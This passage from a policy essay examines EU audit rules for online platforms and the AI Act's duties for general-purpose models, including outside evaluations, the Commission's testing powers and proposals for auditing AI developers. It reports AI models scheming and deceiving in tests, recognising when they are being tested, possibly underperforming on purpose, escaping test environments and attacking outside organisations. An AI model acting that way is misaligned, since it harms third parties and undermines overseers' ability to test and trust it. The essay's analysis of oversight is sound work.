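Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural audits, which use automated accounts to simulate users. An auditor starts with a question and designs user profiles, each with an age, location, interests and habits. The accounts then use the platform according to these profiles, perhaps for weeks, while the auditor records what it shows them. Human testers can do the same on a smaller scale.

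Solarova and colleagues give the example of the ban on profiled ads for minors. The auditor creates one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25. Both sets have the same mix of genders, EU countries and interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness. The auditor builds up a history for each account by searching for and watching videos on its topic, then uses the account for up to an hour a day over a period of, for example, 20 days. The auditor then counts how many ads match each account's interest. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer such ads than the adults' accounts, they would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

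The experiment is promising, but this rule for interpreting it is unsound. Suppose a platform profiles adults but not minors, and 20% of the ads adults see match their interests, compared with 10% for minors, whose matches occur by chance (the numbers are invented). With 100 ads in each group, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this difference about half the time, and the auditor would then wrongly accuse the platform of profiling minors. A platform that did profile minors, but slightly less than adults, could also pass if the auditor collected enough ads.

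It would be better to compare minors with different interests. The auditor could randomly give half of the 14-to-17-year-old accounts a history of watching gaming videos and the other half a history of watching fitness videos, then record the ads while all the accounts watch the same videos. If the gaming accounts see more gaming ads, their history must have influenced which ads they were shown. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when gaming ads make up 15% of the ads in one group and 10% in the other, she would need about 680 ads per group, or more if ads shown to the same account resemble one another. Twenty accounts per group, each seeing two ads a day, would provide 800 ads per group in 20 days.

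Some platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, have stopped showing ads to users they identify as minors. This makes the test easier, because a single ad shown to such an account is a failure. KPMG reports that technical errors sometimes let ads through to users under 18. The auditor could also create accounts that claim to be 20 but behave like 14-year-olds to see how much the platform relies on stated age. If these accounts receive profiled ads, the platform is not necessarily breaking the law, but the Commission would learn what Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" means in practice.

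Simulated users would also suit other duties. Holznagel suggests that auditors submit many reports of illegal content and track how the platform handles them, as happened under an earlier German law on social networks. This would provide much more evidence than inspecting a single confirmation.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that audits with simulated users are hard to carry out, because each platform needs its own software and researchers often script behaviour that no real teenager would follow. One study they cite found that such audits are difficult to replicate, and platforms change so often that results can soon be out of date. Simulated users also can't establish whether a platform's compliance officer is independent or whether it keeps its records. The researchers therefore want to use these audits to supplement traditional ones. The cheapest way to start might be for the Commission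 to prescribe such a test for one or two duties and require every auditor to use the same profiles and metric.

### The first point of entry for embedded AI

These audits now also matter for the AI Act. Under recital 32 of the Act's July 2026 amendments, the DSA's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that count as one themselves. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion when they analyse these documents.

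This should spare companies from describing the same risk twice, but the recital does not remove any duty under the AI Act, because recitals only explain the law. If the ranking tool ran inside a professional network the size of LinkedIn, it would still be a high-risk system, and its provider would still have to carry out a conformity assessment. But the Commission would begin with an audit that does not test the tool against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. If the auditor used Deloitte's wording from the LinkedIn audit, the report would also give no assurance on the algorithm.

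The risk assessments are a weak starting point too. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the campaign group Liberties, compares the first two sets and finds no meaningful progress in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir report that X mostly treats these images as content made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. If the auditor also declines to judge duties under investigation, as BDO did in 2025, the Commission will have no independent conclusion to start from.

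Under Recital 32, the authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore hold a confidential annex that revealed a fault in the ranking tool and still be unable to use it in a case under the AI Act. Anyone can read the published reports, but those versions contain the least technical detail.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, it has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, so its first audit is still to come. That audit will be an early test of the arrangement. On a social network, an auditor who gives no assurance on the algorithms can still examine complaints, advertising and user reports. But ChatGPT's service is the model's answers,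 so the same disclaimer would exclude most of what users need the audit to cover.

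## Outside evaluation of general-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A conformity assessment tests a system against its intended purpose, but the same language model can write poems, rank job applicants and look for security holes. The Act therefore regulates these models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains. Their providers need no conformity assessment, notified body or CE marking. If the vendor builds its ranking tool on another company's language model, the vendor must assess the tool, but nobody has to certify the model.

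Article 53 applies to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. Its main duties, as listed by the testing company Nemko, are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

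These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced.

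A company that signs must examine four risks for every model the chapter covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

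In one possible cyberattack scenario, a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The Code requires the company to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as such a criminal could. Testers should therefore give the model suitable software tools and enough computing time, and may have to train it further. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of tasks won't reveal an ability that nobody thought of.

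The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. For the four listed risks, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The Code does not specify the levels or the margin, so the company sets them itself, just as the vendor set the 5% loss it allowed its ranking tool for career breaks.

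The company puts all this in a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The company must justify its decision, state when that justification would no longer hold, and include all relevant test results. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version first and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

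The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view. If a model behaves alarmingly in 2% of its test runs, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need 149 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and probably should routinely. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

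### When outsiders have to test the model

Besides its own tests, the company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. A model released before the Code was published can serve as the reference, even if no outsider tested it, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model, but a mistake about the older model can carry over to the new one.

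The second exception applies if the company looks for evaluators early and finds none who are qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company may release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that uses either exception must justify it in its model report.

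Where neither exception applies, the Code is fairly generous to the evaluators:

| Question | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | People with relevant expertise, good information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company |
| How much time do they get? | Enough for the risk and the method; at least 20 business days is "appropriate" in most cases |
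| What can they see? | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Can the company watch? | It may not store or analyse the tests' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission |

The company still chooses the evaluators, though it has to explain its choice to the AI Office. The Code does not specify when fees make an evaluator financially dependent on a developer. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer is hard to call independent, but a company could dispute this under the Code's wording.

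Evaluators' freedom to publish depends on whether they work before or after the model's release. After release, the company must give some evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the first exception. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This limit does not expressly cover evaluations before release. For those, the company must include any available evaluators' reports in its model report and leave the evaluators in control of publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. An evaluator bound by a strict agreement could therefore find a serious fault and be unable to tell the public.

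### Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of about one hour to almost four and a half hours. METR could read the model's written reasoning, but its conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not check itself. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it was published.

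Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That version schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised against using it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic included this advice in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. It released a later version, which it considered largely free of the problem. To judge the released version, readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests.

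In early 2026, Apollo ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. This was the right decision, because a clean result would have looked like evidence of safety.

These cases are unusually informative because the terms or the verdict became public. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper discussed below, found that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

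### Proving that a model can, and that it cannot

An evaluation can prove that a model has a capability. In an invented example, a model is asked to break into a test network 200 times and succeeds once. If the evaluator has checked that the break-in was real, that one success proves the model can do it. Even this low success rate is a risk, because an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts at a rate of one success in 200 has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

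If all 200 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the formula used for the misread CVs. At that rate the attacker would almost certainly succeed too. More attempts would lower this upper limit, but only for the prompts and tools she used. Someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to software she did not have. She can report that she did not find the capability, how hard she looked and with what tools, but she cannot report that the model lacks it.

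A model's successful attack on a test network also does not show that it could bring down a hospital, because the test network may have had no staff watching for intruders. To estimate risk from a test result, the evaluator has to make assumptions about who would attack, with what resources and against what defences.

| Claim about a model | What an evaluation can contribute |
|---|---|
| It can exploit this kind of security flaw | Proof, from one verified success |
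| Users can get around its safeguards | Proof, from one verified success |
| It is no more capable than last year's model | Good evidence, for the tasks and tools that both models received |
| It cannot help a novice build a weapon | Some evidence, limited to the methods that the testers tried |
| It will not act against its developer's instructions in normal use | Weak evidence if the model can recognise tests |
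| Its overall risk is acceptable | Part of the evidence for what is also a value judgement |

Developers most want to make the claims in the last three rows because those claims justify a release. The Code's safety margin is supposed to cover what the tests may have missed, but nobody knows how much that is, so there is no obvious way to calculate the right size for the margin.

### Who has signed, and what signing is worth

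The Commission has confirmed that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the code on marking AI-generated content are adequate ways to demonstrate compliance, but neither creates a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards could do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing that code gives companies more legal certainty and less paperwork than proving compliance by other means.

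By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

Outsiders can assess companies against the Code's standard even if those companies have not signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, used the Code's provisions on evaluators as a reference when it compared external testing at eight developers. Four of the eight, Meta and three Chinese companies, were not signatories.

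### The Commission's power to test models itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The first is to check compliance when the information it requested from the company is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives.

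*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that run it. The Commission may also inspect and change the state of the running system. Its access can include everything the company's own employees have access to. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

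This is far more access than other auditors get under the Act. The Commission must show only that the access is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, whereas a notified body must first try all other means. Switching off the logs also makes it harder for a company to recognise the evaluators' queries and give them special answers.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, so here the company does not choose its examiner. The company may object to an expert, but it has no veto. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts or draw on the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the company or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could cause a shortage of experts, because the people who know best how to test advanced models often learned by working with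 the developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to decide how much a recent contract matters.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

### What the Commission has done so far

Nothing public indicates that the Commission had used Article 92 by early December 2026. Its AI Office has started with written questions, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also appointed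 a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

A second set of questions concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

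*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it will have met the first condition for an evaluation.

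Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, and both models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies may nevertheless have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, which supports that view. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, so a court may have to settle the question.

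Uuk also reports on an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Article 92 already provides the legal power for much of this, but the AI Office may lack the staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

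### Auditing the whole company

An evaluator who only queried the finished models could not have found out whether the companies' test environments were secure. That is one argument for auditing the developer as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for such audits. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes them. Under the proposal, auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make decisions about safety.

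Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly statements about a particular system, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed as the minimum for all frontier developers |
| 2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as the next goal for the leading companies |
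| 3 | Wider and deeper conclusions that take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels would be useful even if nobody adopted the rest of the proposal. METR's report on GPT-5 and a certificate from a firm that had only read OpenAI's policies could both be called "independent assessments", but readers who knew their levels would see that they provide different degrees of assurance. The table also shows that even at the level proposed for the leading companies, an auditor could not rule out that the company had seriously misled them.

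Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds, for example after a major update. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo, which would probably gain work if the proposal succeeded.

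Demand for outside audits may grow quickly. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters.

One objection is that auditors have no agreed thresholds to apply. If a company's own policy is the main criterion, a developer with a lax policy can pass more easily than one with a strict policy. Comparing companies with the industry's best practice helps only if that practice is good enough. Auditors could still establish whether a company keeps its promises, which is worth knowing, but they could not tell the public how much risk is acceptable.

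Another objection is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and the Code excuses companies that cannot find any. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation and joint teams from several organisations. They also admit that audits could become a checkbox exercise unless the number of auditors grows fast without a loss of quality. A deadline a few weeks away makes that outcome more likely.

The most serious objection is that every additional outsider with access to a model's parameters could leak them. Brundage and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues, would have auditors examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises. They also suggest letting an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share. This would protect the information, but the auditor would have to trust the summary and perhaps the company that built the system.

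Evaluators have to prevent a model from escaping its test environment, as well as from being stolen. To find out what the model can do, they need a version with few or no safeguards, and they may have to give it tools for attacking computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their models in the summer of 2026, even though they have far more money and staff than any evaluator.
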